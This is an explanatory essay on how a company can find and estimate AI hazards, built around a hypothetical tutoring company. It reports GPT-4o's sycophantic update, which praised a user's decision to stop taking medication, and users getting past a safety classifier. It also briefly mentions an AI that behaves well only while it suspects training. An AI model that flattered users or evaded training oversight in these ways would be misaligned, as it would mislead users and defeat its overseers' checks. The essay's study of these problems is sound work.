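Red-teaming contests can leave out social harms. Weedon notes that OpenAI's challenge did not emphasize misinformation, child sexual abuse material or chatbot relationships that end in tragedy, the subject of the lawsuits against the company. A contest to find new problems has some reason to leave out known ones, but Weedon asks whether companies are acting on what they already know. She also wants them to publish which findings they acted on and why.

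Many findings never become public. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 of their 8,648 successful attacks. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, but only the British and American institutes received the full set. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offers $25,000 for a single prompt that defeats the model's biological safeguards on five questions, and it puts all findings under a non-disclosure agreement.

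It makes sense to keep a working attack secret, especially one involving biology, but secrecy is harder to justify for a description of what went wrong. CAISI's case was useful to other developers because OpenAI described the kind of failure without publishing instructions for the attack. McGregor and colleagues suggest a public database of flaws, like the one the US government keeps for software vulnerabilities. Without one, each company has to discover the same problems for itself, and a contest's judges can't easily tell whether a finding is new.

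### Designing a search for the tutor

The tutoring company should probably run both kinds of exercise. Before every release, a security tester, perhaps with an automated tool, can try to extract stored remarks. For the open search, the company could recruit teachers, a school nurse and some 18-year-olds who have just left school, and pay them by the hour. Each would play the same invented pupil for six weeks, so that the tutor's memory has time to fill up, and some should use a shared laptop.

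An engineer and a teacher should read every report together and first check whether a safeguard already in the risk register would have prevented the problem. If not, the report needs its own entry, even if a published taxonomy has a heading that covers it. Reports that nobody can reproduce should go on a separate list, with the date and the version of the tutor, because a second tester may describe the same thing a month later. The company will also need someone qualified to judge each report. If a tester reports that the tutor gave bad advice about an eating disorder, for example, the nurse would have to assess it because the engineer isn't qualified to.

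## Finding harms after release: usage data, user reports and incident databases

Some harms are too rare for testers to find before release, however well they design their tests. Suppose a harm occurs in one of every million conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 tests is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. If people then have 100 million conversations a day with the model, the harm occurs about 100 times a day.

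Testers who find no cases of a harm can still estimate how common it might be. If the true rate is p, the chance of no cases in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. If 12,000 prompts, the size of AILuminate's official test, produced no cases, the upper bound would be one in 4,000, or 25,000 cases a day among 100 million daily conversations. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need three million tests with no cases, prompts that resemble real use, and graders who recognise the harm when it occurs.

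Small companies have the opposite problem of seeing too few cases. If 5,000 pupils each use the homework tutor once every school day, the tutoring company gets about a million conversations a year. It would expect one case of the harm in that time and would probably put it down to chance. The developer of the underlying model is better placed to see a pattern.

### Studying conversations without reading them

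Developers can't read 100 million conversations a day, and most users wouldn't want them to. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built a system called Clio to get round both problems. *Clio* (2024) compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people are searching for without showing who they are. It works in five steps:

1. A language model describes each conversation briefly, for example by what the user asked for, and leaves out identifying details.
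2. Software groups similar descriptions.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or users, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of the cut-off.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy, from 1 (it contains names or similar identifiers) to 5 (it contains only general details).
5. The system sorts the groups under broader headings for analysts to browse.

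Clio can find uses that Anthropic hadn't expected, because analysts don't have to decide beforehand what to look for. According to *What LLM Users Want*, Clio showed that many users had found ways past the company's safety classifier to get sexually explicit role-play. It also found groups of conversations that the classifier had wrongly flagged or passed. *Clio* describes a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, though each conversation looked harmless by itself.

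The privacy cut-off makes rare harms harder to find. A harm that occurs in one conversation in a million would need about 50 million conversations to fill a group of 50, even if the software grouped every case correctly. The cut-off may also protect people less than it seems to. A group of 50 hides one person only if the other 49 conversations are genuine, and an attacker with several accounts could in principle write those 49. *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from Clio's summaries.

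Once analysts know which harm they are looking for, they can count it with a classifier, without grouping conversations first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) did this for conversations that could weaken users' own judgement, for example by distorting their picture of reality or making a moral decision for them. To develop the definitions, the researchers had a model summarise conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. They then sampled 1,499,397 Claude interactions from 12 to 19 December 2025. Automatic screening picked out 110,233 of them for closer classification, and nobody read the raw text. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to weaken the user's judgement. Users tended to rate conversations with more of this potential higher, so a company that relied on its rating buttons would have counted some of the worst conversations as successes.

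Both methods would probably miss the boy's exposed secret. In the log, the tutor kindly asks a pupil how things are at home. The classmate looking at the screen isn't in the log, so the company would learn about him only if somebody told it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, ChatGPT's users noticed within days that an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, had made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of honest answers. OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. In posts on 29 April and 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked helpful alone, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the signal that had been holding back sycophancy.

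Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk, but the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished rolling out the ChatGPT update on Friday 25 April. Over the weekend, users posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising bad business ideas and, in one case, a decision to stop taking medication. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

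The trial with users was unlikely to catch this fault because people often enjoy flattery. The expert testers had noticed a real problem, but their evidence was only an impression, and the quantitative results looked good. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers were good. It also planned to let some users try new versions early and comment on them.

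Users noticed the flattery quickly because it appeared in ordinary conversations everywhere at once. They are much less likely to report a change that develops over three months, or one that mostly affects people who are unwell and welcome the agreement. Restoring the old version didn't settle whether GPT-4o had such effects, and many of the lawsuits against OpenAI concern the model's behaviour over much longer periods.

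### Measuring distress and emotional reliance

OpenAI published estimates of these slower problems in October 2025, when ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. The headcounts in the last column come from simple multiplication.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Of 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
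| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI warned that, with conversations this rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures a lot. Suppose one message in 2,000 shows signs of suicidal thinking, and a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. In a million messages, it would catch 450 of the 500 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than a third of the flagged messages would be real cases. The people who check the classifier also disagree with each other. Clinicians who reviewed replies for OpenAI reached the same verdict in 71% to 77% of cases.

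The estimates don't show whether ChatGPT caused any of the distress. About one in twenty American adults has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so some were bound to mention it to a chatbot. An experiment can better separate cause from coincidence. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one with nearly 1,000 people over four weeks and reported in March 2025 that heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers assigned people to voice or text and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to chat, so lonely people may have chatted for longer.

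In response to what it measured, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models, which had not covered either before.

### Three incident databases

Developers choose which of their usage data to publish. Outsiders rely more on incident databases, which collect public reports of harm.

| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
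|---|---|---|---|
| How records get in | People submit reports and editors review them | Contributors compile public reports | Software collects news in several languages |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Incidents and also controversies | Events in which AI directly or indirectly led to harm |
| Harm that hasn't happened | "Issue" | May count as a controversy | "Hazard" |

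The AI Incident Database and the OECD define incidents differently, so they can classify the same event differently. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The database counts this as an incident because it nearly caused harm, while the OECD would probably call it a hazard because nobody was hurt. Paeth and colleagues expect "hazard" to become the usual word and plan to align the database's "issues" category with it.

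Even with an agreed definition, editors have to decide what counts as a single incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against thousands of families. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended, and editors could reasonably record one incident or one for each family. A popular chatbot with a tiny error rate can fail thousands of people in the same way, so the AI Incident Database proposed recording such repeats as "variants" of a known incident. Harm spread thinly across society is the hardest to record, because no single person may be able to show that it happened.

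The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker uses a language model to label incidents in the AI Incident Database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced it as a proof of concept. The Initiative says that the model agrees with experts about as much as two experts agree with each other, but that agreement can be low. In a pilot reported in *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026), two reviewers separately rated ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was 0.31 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for close answers.

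The models did worst at assigning the EU AI Act's risk levels, where four of the eight agreed with the reviewers' consensus less often than expected by chance. After the team rewrote the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched the reviewers' own level of agreement on all five classifications. But the team had based the new instructions on mistakes made on those same ten incidents, and it plans to set aside some incidents for later checks.

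### Why a rise in reports need not be a rise in harm

Counts from the AI Incident Database have grown fast. IT-Online, summarising a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial, gives 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, an increase of about 150% in two years. Stanford HAI, using the same database, gives only 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, probably because editors keep adding incidents from past years, which makes later counts higher. Combining Stanford HAI's 2024 figure with IT-Online's 2025 figure would show a rise of 94%, while each source alone shows about 50%.

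The number of incidents recorded can also depend on how fast the editors work. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), the database logged 101 incidents, numbered 1153 to 1253, between August and October 2025. Atherton's next two round-ups cover 108 and 109 new records, some of which describe older events. These similar totals may reflect how many reports the editors can process in three months more than how many harms occurred.

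The OECD monitor isn't limited in this way, but its counts depend on the user's query. Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) reports a peak of 844 a month in early 2024 from the same monitor, but it includes hazards as well as incidents. That probably explains much of the gap, though the monitor's methods may also have changed. As a result, AI harm appears to be at a record high in one series and to have peaked two years earlier in the other.

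Incident counts are also hard to interpret without a measure of how many people use AI. Between late 2023 and late 2025, ChatGPT's weekly users rose about eightfold, from 100 million to 800 million, while incidents in the tracker rose about two-and-a-half-fold. Reported incidents per user therefore fell, but the comparison is crude because many incidents don't involve chatbots. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. Someone who loses money to a deepfake may never have used AI.

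Harm itself may still be changing. Daniel Atherton, who writes the database's round-ups, told TIME that global reporting is "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms". The tutoring case wouldn't be in any of the databases, since no newspaper covered it. Allianz says that insurers can also find it hard to identify AI's part in a loss, and that some losses are recorded under headings such as cyber or product liability.

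The mix of reports is more informative than the total, but it is strongly biased towards events with a date and a victim. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the share of fraud and scams rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The tracker has never recorded more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in a year. The experts in the MIT Delphi study put two risks from that domain, competitive dynamics and power centralisation, among their five most severe, but a company that prioritised risks by incident counts would put them last.

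### Reporting flaws and serious incidents

An outsider may also find a flaw before it hurts anyone. In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it output parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Software security has routines for reporting flaws, but an AI researcher may not know whom to tell, whether the company will ban the account used for testing, or whether other companies' models have the same flaw.

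*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for flaw reports, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and a centre that passes each report to every developer it might concern. The centre matters most for finding risks, because models often share weaknesses, as the UK AISI and Gray Swan contest showed. It should also send relevant reports to companies that sell products built on someone else's model.

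Ordinary users need a simpler way to report problems, but a thumbs-down button only lets them mark a reply as bad, not explain why. A pupil can't use it to report that a classmate read the screen. The tutoring company could add a button labelled "something went wrong", with a short text box and an option to request a call from a teacher.

Reporting laws mostly cover the most serious events. Beyond the deadlines in California and New York, Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if it disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a lawyer could argue that the boy's case qualifies if the tutor is high-risk. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay. California's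 SB 53 also lets the public report critical incidents to the state, but their reports must meet the same high threshold.

### How the choice of reports shapes what a supervisor sees

Cebrian and colleagues simulated a regulator that had to choose which reports to investigate because it could handle only about half of the work arriving each month. On average, 25 reports a month came from ordinary users, 12 from organised crowdsourcing and five from experts. Each report had a priority score of log(1 + a × d), where d was the potential damage and a was the accessibility, a number between 0 and 1 for how easily people could run into the problem.

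The researchers ran each of four policies 100 times over 15 simulated months:

| Policy | Mean damage score of the reports processed |
|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 |
| Random choice | 205 |
| Highest priority first | 559 |
| High priority, spread across types of risk | 458 |

Putting high-priority reports first therefore caught much more serious problems. But experts' reports scored higher, so the supervisor processed a larger share of them. In a second stage, the researchers assumed that people report more when the supervisor processes their reports and less when it doesn't. Experts then reported more over time, and users and crowdsourced testers reported less. Problems reported mostly by users, such as harmful content, came back, and the supervisor received fewer and fewer reports of them.

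Much of this follows from the researchers' assumptions. They scaled experts' damage scores five times as high as users' scores, and the simulated experts never report privacy, misinformation or bias. A typical user's report with an accessibility of 0.7 and damage of 100 scores log 71, or about 4.3, while an expert's report with 0.3 and 500 scores about 5.0. The expert's report also takes more than four times as much work at the median, so a supervisor could often get a higher total score from its staff's time by processing several users' reports instead. The paper's formula for its priority policy has that aim, yet the simulated policy picked reports that took more work than those picked by first come, first served.

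Cebrian and colleagues also applied the method to 152,296 real ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content. This is a limited check because nobody had reported those conversations to a supervisor, and the damage scores came from software that measures toxic language, which would have given ChatGPT's praise for stopping medication a score close to zero.

The mechanism is still plausible, because few people keep writing to an office that never answers. A supervisor can weaken it with little effort by setting aside part of its time for reports chosen at random. If the tutoring company gets 60 reports a month and can investigate 30, it could pick 25 by priority score and draw 5 at random from the remaining 35. It should also tell every pupil and teacher who sends a report what it did in response, even if it did nothing.

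## Checking what a search has missed

The tutoring company has collected hazards from published lists, teachers, pupils, experts, testers and users' reports, but it still doesn't know how many it has missed. It can compare its register with other people's lists and with harms that have already happened. It can also run separate searches and use the overlap between them to estimate how many hazards nobody has found. Neither method can detect a hazard that every searcher overlooks for the same reason.

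### The thinnest parts of the MIT Repository

A company that borrows a list should find out where the list is thin. *The AI Risk Repository* gives two measures for each of its 24 subdomains: the share of frameworks that mention it, and the share of all entries that fall under it. These are the five subdomains that the fewest frameworks mention, with privacy for comparison:

| Subdomain | Frameworks that mention it | Share of all entries |
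|---|---|---|
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | Under 1% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 3% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 16% | 1% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 16% | 1% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |
| Compromise of privacy | 56% | 5% |

The smallest percentages represent only a few documents. Two frameworks mention AI welfare, or 3%. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, gave the figure as 2% in 2024, when the Repository covered 43 frameworks, so the increase amounts to one extra document. Five frameworks mention multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, and one of the five covers only those risks. The share mentioning competitive dynamics rose more substantially, from 12% to 21%, but the team found the newer frameworks through recommendations, so the rise may partly reflect who made the recommendations.

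Two of the subdomains probably get more coverage than they appear to, because coders put each entry under only one heading. Pollution of the information ecosystem overlaps with large-scale disinformation, which 51% of frameworks mention, and unequal performance overlaps with unfair discrimination, which 63% mention.

A risk can also be prominent in writing about AI risk but get little attention in governance documents. Concentration of power appears in 41% of frameworks, and the MIT Delphi panel ranked it among the five most severe risks. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that it was among the five risks covered by the fewest governance documents.

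### What developers, researchers and incidents leave out

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares risks that developers name, risks that researchers name, and harms that have happened. To collect the developers' risks, the team downloaded 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations or misuse. They found such sections in 64,116 cards, but 52,983 of those contained only the template's placeholder text. In the end, 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, had any substantive information on risk.

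GPT-4o extracted 37,401 mentions of risk from these cards and sorted them into the MIT Repository's seven domains. It classified each mention three times, and the team kept a category only if the model assigned it at least twice. GPT-4o sorted 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database in the same way. To represent researchers' views, the team used the 967 risks then in the Repository, with the labels its own coders had given them.

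| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus AI system failures | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

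In model cards, developers mostly describe problems they can see while building and testing a model, such as biased outputs or texts that are too long for it. If the tutoring company relied on these cards, it would read a lot about bias but almost nothing about pupils becoming dependent on a chatbot.

The team concludes that developers and researchers both tend to overlook misuse and misinformation. The evidence on misuse is strong for developers, since fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents. It is weaker for researchers, because the gap is only five percentage points and different coders labelled the two sources. When GPT-4o relabelled the researchers' risks as a check, it moved 32 into misuse and 26 into misinformation, each about 3% of the total. Some risks must also have moved out of these categories, so the net effect is uncertain, but labelling could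 explain part of both gaps.

The comparison also counts copied risk sections, which could distort it. Many developers adapt an existing model and reuse its card, and 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates. However, the shares of the two largest categories are almost the same after the team removes duplicates, so copying probably didn't distort the comparison much. The data also leaves out companies' internal records, and it dates from July 2024, so it can't show whether the chatbot lawsuits have since changed what developers write.

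A category with many incidents that researchers rarely mention is a likely blind spot. The reverse is harder to interpret. Socioeconomic harm makes up 18% of researchers' risks but 4% of incidents, which the team sees as foresight because such harms develop slowly and are hard to trace. It could equally be a false alarm, or a harm that somebody prevented. Incident counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so someone would have to measure the harm directly, for example by tracking wages in an occupation that uses AI heavily.

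The tutoring company can run the same comparison. At the end of each term, it should check whether the register already had an entry for each complaint and incident. If nine out of twelve did, the company missed a quarter of them, and it should ask who could have told it about the other three.

### Why some risks are thin

**Harms that build up slowly** have no subdomain of their own, because harms as different as lost writing skills and lost trust can develop gradually. Short tests and incident databases miss them, and they may outlast the model that caused them, because developers often replace a model before its long-term effects appear.

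**Interactions between AI systems** are often nobody's responsibility to check. Developers document one model at a time, and most frameworks were written with a single language model in mind. If a parent's AI assistant asked the tutor for a progress report and received the boy's remark about his father, both products might still have passed their own tests.

Concentration of power rarely looks like a risk from any one company, and developers mention it in at most 0.3% of cases, according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. A firm that grew dominant would record that as success, and the harm doesn't happen on a single day when a newspaper could report it.

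**Damage to shared information** has a similar problem. Fact-checkers can count false articles, but nobody can trace people's loss of trust in true articles to a particular false one.

**Harms outside English-speaking countries** are hard to spot because the categories describe kinds of harm, not places. *The AI Risk Repository* would exclude a Yoruba-language framework on harms in Nigeria because it takes only English documents that aren't limited to one location. The governance documents and the Delphi panel have a similar Western slant, so comparing these sources won't reveal the gap. Finding harms such as pictures that break religious rules took local recruitment, as in the image audits by students in Ghana, Nigeria and India.

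**The welfare of AI systems** is disputed because people disagree about whether an AI could ever be sentient, and an AI that was harmed could not file a complaint. The Repository's rules also reduce its coverage of the topic, because they exclude documents about a single category of risk. That is probably why *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, isn't among the 74 frameworks, although the team cites it.

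### Neglect and reasoned exclusion

A risk missing from a list wasn't necessarily overlooked. OpenAI, for example, tests for bias outside its Preparedness Framework. DeepMind's researchers deliberately left out distant capabilities, and NIST left out risks without existing evidence. Both published their reasons, so readers can disagree with their decisions. Without a stated reason, readers can't tell whether a risk was left out deliberately or overlooked.

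The tutoring company should therefore record what it has left out, why, and what would make it reconsider:

| Excluded risk | Reason | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|
| Help with building weapons | The model's developer tests for this and blocks it | The company changes models or the developer weakens its filters |
| Harm to the AI system itself | The company can't alter how the developer trains the model | The developer or a regulator publishes guidance for firms that use it |

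The second reason is open to challenge. *The AI Risk Repository* argues that AI welfare deserves attention until people can confidently rule out sentience in increasingly advanced systems. That is a good reason for a general catalogue to keep AI welfare as a heading, but a firm with no influence over training can reasonably leave the question to the developer, as long as it records that decision.

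A team can also look for missed risks in empty combinations of categories. Crossing the Repository's causes with its domains, for example, turns up no entry under overreliance for a risk that arises wholly before deployment. There is no obvious reason why overreliance couldn't happen then. A developer's staff might trust an AI system's own report on its safety tests and release a model they would otherwise have held back. Some empty combinations will make no sense, but a team can go through its own in an hour.

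### Whether catastrophic and present harms crowd each other out

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter's focus on hypothetical risks drew attention away from existing harms, including worker exploitation and the concentration of power. Their argument has a practical basis, because legislators and safety teams have limited time and a company may be more comfortable discussing a distant catastrophe than its current product. California's SB 53, for instance, does not cover a chatbot that harms many people in separate incidents.

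People who worry about catastrophes argue that present harms crowd them out. Present harms have victims, and lawyers and journalists to take up their cases, while a catastrophe may leave no chance to learn from the first case. They can also point to *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, in which AI that pursues its own goals makes up less than 1% of the risks developers mention and less than 1% of recorded harms.

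Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the first claim in experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants who read headlines about AI as an existential threat became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't show how companies divide their budgets or how researchers divide their time.

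The published lists also show no sign that concern about AI pursuing its own goals crowds out concern about unfair discrimination. *The AI Risk Repository* codes 72 frameworks by the risks they mention. Of the 35 that mention AI pursuing its own goals, 21 (60%) also mention unfair discrimination, compared with 24 (65%) of the other 37.

The two concerns probably start to compete later, when people decide what to test and regulate. Even then, one needn't exclude the other. In 2025, California's governor signed SB 53 and, within a few weeks, a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The dispute matters less for identifying risks than either side suggests, because adding a line to a register takes almost no effort.

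### Estimating the unseen from two searches

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method, called capture–recapture, can also estimate how many hazards there are, with searches by two teams in place of the two catches.

If team A finds 40 hazards in the tutor and team B, working separately, finds 30, the company can compare the lists. Suppose 20 hazards are on both. Team B found 20 of team A's 40, or half. If it also found half of all the hazards that exist, its 30 are half of 60:

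N = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together the two teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 hazards. The estimated total is about 60, so about 10 remain unseen. Because of chance alone, the true total could be anywhere from about 50 to 70.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as the same hazard. Matching entries by broad headings might give 25 in common, which lowers the estimated total to 48. The teams have found 45 of those, so three remain. Someone stricter might accept only 15 matches, which raises the total to 80 and leaves 25 unseen. The company should choose its matching rule before it sees the lists, because otherwise anyone keen to launch will prefer the broad headings.

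The more serious problem is that the arithmetic assumes the two searches are independent. Teams that start from the same taxonomy and have taken the same courses tend to find the same hazards. Suppose the tutor has 100 hazards, 50 of which are on published lists. Each team finds 70% of the listed hazards and 10% of the others, which is 35 + 5 = 40. The expected overlap is (0.7 × 0.7 × 50) + (0.1 × 0.1 × 50) = 25, so the estimated total is 40 × 40 / 25 = 64. Together the teams have found 55 hazards, so they believe that nine are missing when 45 are.

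If neither team could find any of the unlisted hazards, the estimate would be 50 no matter how many there were. Two teams of software engineers would both miss the shared laptop, and their agreement would make the register look nearly complete. Two teams that ask the same language model for ideas have the same problem, even if they never speak to each other.

The formula can also overestimate the total. If engineers search the code and teachers search the classroom, they may find only five hazards in common, and the formula gives 40 × 30 / 5 = 240, which is probably much too high. But the company can still learn from the small overlap that the two groups search very different places and that neither has found nearly all the hazards.

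So the company should keep the teams apart, give them different methods and withhold the published lists until both have finished. Even then, it is safest to read the estimate as the number of hazards that searches like these could find.

### The chance that the next report is new

The Good–Turing rule estimates the chance that the next report will describe a new hazard, using only one set of reports. If 12 of 100 reports each describe a hazard that appears in no other report, that chance is about 12%. Alan Turing devised the idea while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

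The hazard in any one report is new compared with the other 99 only if none of them includes it, which is true of 12 of the 100 reports.

The company can also predict how many new hazards a further batch will reveal, with a formula that Good and George Toulmin published in 1956. If 12 hazards appear once, seven twice and three three times, the next 50 reports, half as many as before, should reveal about:

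12 × 0.5 − 7 × 0.5² + 3 × 0.5³ ≈ 4.6

The remaining terms are tiny. The formula becomes erratic when the company uses it to predict many more reports than it already has.

The 12% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 100 reports, and the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 22%. It also doesn't measure how severe the unseen hazards are or how many there are. The next new hazard might be a spelling mistake or a pupil in danger. A 12% chance could come from about two dozen unseen hazards that each account for one report in 200, or from thousands of much rarer ones.

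This estimate also depends on the reports being independent. If a class discusses a fault and twenty pupils report it, the duplicates lower the estimate. Paying testers only for new findings raises it, because they then avoid duplicates. If pupils never report embarrassing problems, the estimate can reach zero while all of those problems remain. It applies only to the people who send reports, so the company should calculate it separately for pupils, teachers and testers, and start again when it changes the model.

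### Rare failures of a known kind

Testers who know which harm they are looking for can sometimes estimate how often a model produces it without seeing it in that model's own replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a method for this called importance sampling. Researchers make an unsafe version of the model that often produces harmful replies, then weight each reply by how much less likely the original model would be to write it. If 20% of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and the original is on average 2,000 times less likely to write them, the original's rate is 0.2 / 2,000, or one in 10,000. The paper reports estimating rates of about that size with 500 samples, whereas testing the original directly would take thousands of replies to find even one case.

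The method still needs someone to define a harmful reply, so it measures a hazard already on the register. It also estimates the risk for particular inputs, and users will type others. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives three reasons why a system could still behave catastrophically after adversarial training, which trains it on the failures that testers find. Users might try inputs that nobody considered during training. Attackers might put more resources into the search than the developer did. And an intelligent system might behave well whenever it suspects that it is in training.

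The last possibility undermines every estimate in this section. Fish that recognise the net and avoid it won't appear in either catch, so the ecologist will underestimate how many fish the lake holds.

### Deciding when to stop

The most natural stopping rule is to quit after a long run of nothing new. The team behind *The AI Risk Repository* used a stricter version when it screened papers. It would stop only after meeting four conditions:

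1. It had found all four papers that it already knew to be important.
2. It had screened at least twice as many records as it expected to be relevant.
3. It had screened more than 10% of the pile.
4. It had read 50 records in a row without finding a relevant one.

The first condition was useful because the team had already met the other three before it switched screening models and found the last known paper. A rule based only on dry runs would have ended the search too soon. The database search found only 21 of the 43 documents in the first edition. Another 13 came from references and citations, and experts suggested the other nine.

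When a method stops turning up new risks, this therefore suggests that the method is exhausted, and it makes sense to try another. The tutoring company might stop interviewing teachers after three interviews in a row add nothing, then interview school nurses or read a sample of complaints about other tutors. It should end the search only when different kinds of method have all stopped turning up new risks.

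Engineers can estimate how many faults a search has missed by planting some themselves. Suppose they plant ten in a copy of an AI tutor without telling the testers. If the testers find eight of the ten, they have probably found about 80% of the natural faults too. If they also found 24 natural faults, there would be roughly 30 in total, six of them still unseen. Planted faults tend to be easier to find than natural ones, so the testers have probably missed more than six.

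The company could also use cost to decide when to stop searching. If reviewing a report takes $60 of staff time and 12% of reports reveal a new hazard, each new hazard costs $500 to find. If only 2% do, each costs $3,000. That is worth paying to find a hazard that could seriously hurt a child, but it is a lot to spend on finding a confusing menu. The company could therefore stop looking for minor faults early and keep searching the areas where a miss would be worst, such as self-harm and private information.

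In practice the school term often determines when searching stops. When that happens, the company should record which searches it cut short, so that the next person to open the register doesn't assume they were finished.

### Precautions against hazards nobody has named

Whatever rule the company uses, it will miss some hazards, so it needs protections that don't depend on identifying them. The best protections remove a source of many harms. If the tutor deletes conversations after 30 days, an older remark can't reappear on a shared screen, feed a guess about a pupil's family, leak in a hack or cause harm in a way nobody has imagined. Narrow permissions work similarly, since a tutor that can't send messages can't send a damaging one. Both measures make the tutor less useful, because it would forget how a pupil struggled with fractions last term and couldn't remind anyone about homework.

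A small trial before a wide release limits how many people an unknown hazard can reach, but it will reliably detect only common hazards. In a trial with 200 pupils, a hazard that affects one pupil in 100 each month has an 87% chance of appearing in the first month. For one that affects one pupil in 2,000, the chance is about 10%. A larger or longer trial helps, but rare harms will usually appear after the full release, so the company also needs to be able to withdraw a feature quickly and contact the people it affected.

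None of this helps if nobody notices the harm. To catch slow harms, the company can measure how pupils are doing overall, as well as the hazards on its register. In a well-known example from medicine, doctors in the 1980s gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent deaths. A large American trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo and counted deaths of every kind, and 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, so they would have looked successful in a trial that measured only heartbeats.

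Schools already keep broad measures of this sort, such as absences, visits to the nurse and marks in writing. The company could ask for the totals and compare schools that use the tutor with similar schools that don't, or introduce the tutor in randomly chosen schools first. A rise in visits to the nurse would give the company a reason to investigate, though it wouldn't show what had gone wrong.

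## Which AI hazards were foreseen and which were surprises

Precautions against hazards that nobody has identified cost money, so a company would like to know how often hazards appear without warning. This is hard to judge from the record, because after almost any harm somebody can find an old document that mentions something like it, and the published lists of AI risks contain many possible matches.

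### Scoring a warning fairly

To score a warning, we need to know when someone first stated the hazard clearly, when it first occurred, how closely the event matched the statement, and whether anyone acted in time. A clear statement is one that could have turned out false. "People will misuse AI" is not clear in this sense because it fits every crime that involves a chatbot, but "People will use face-swapping software to make pornography of women they know" is, because it might never have happened.

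Dates make a prediction easier to check. In *Predictions*, the State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors, grades its own forecasts and attributes its misses more to timing than to direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The review concludes that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". That standard is too strict for hazards, because a warning that comes three years early still leaves time to prepare.

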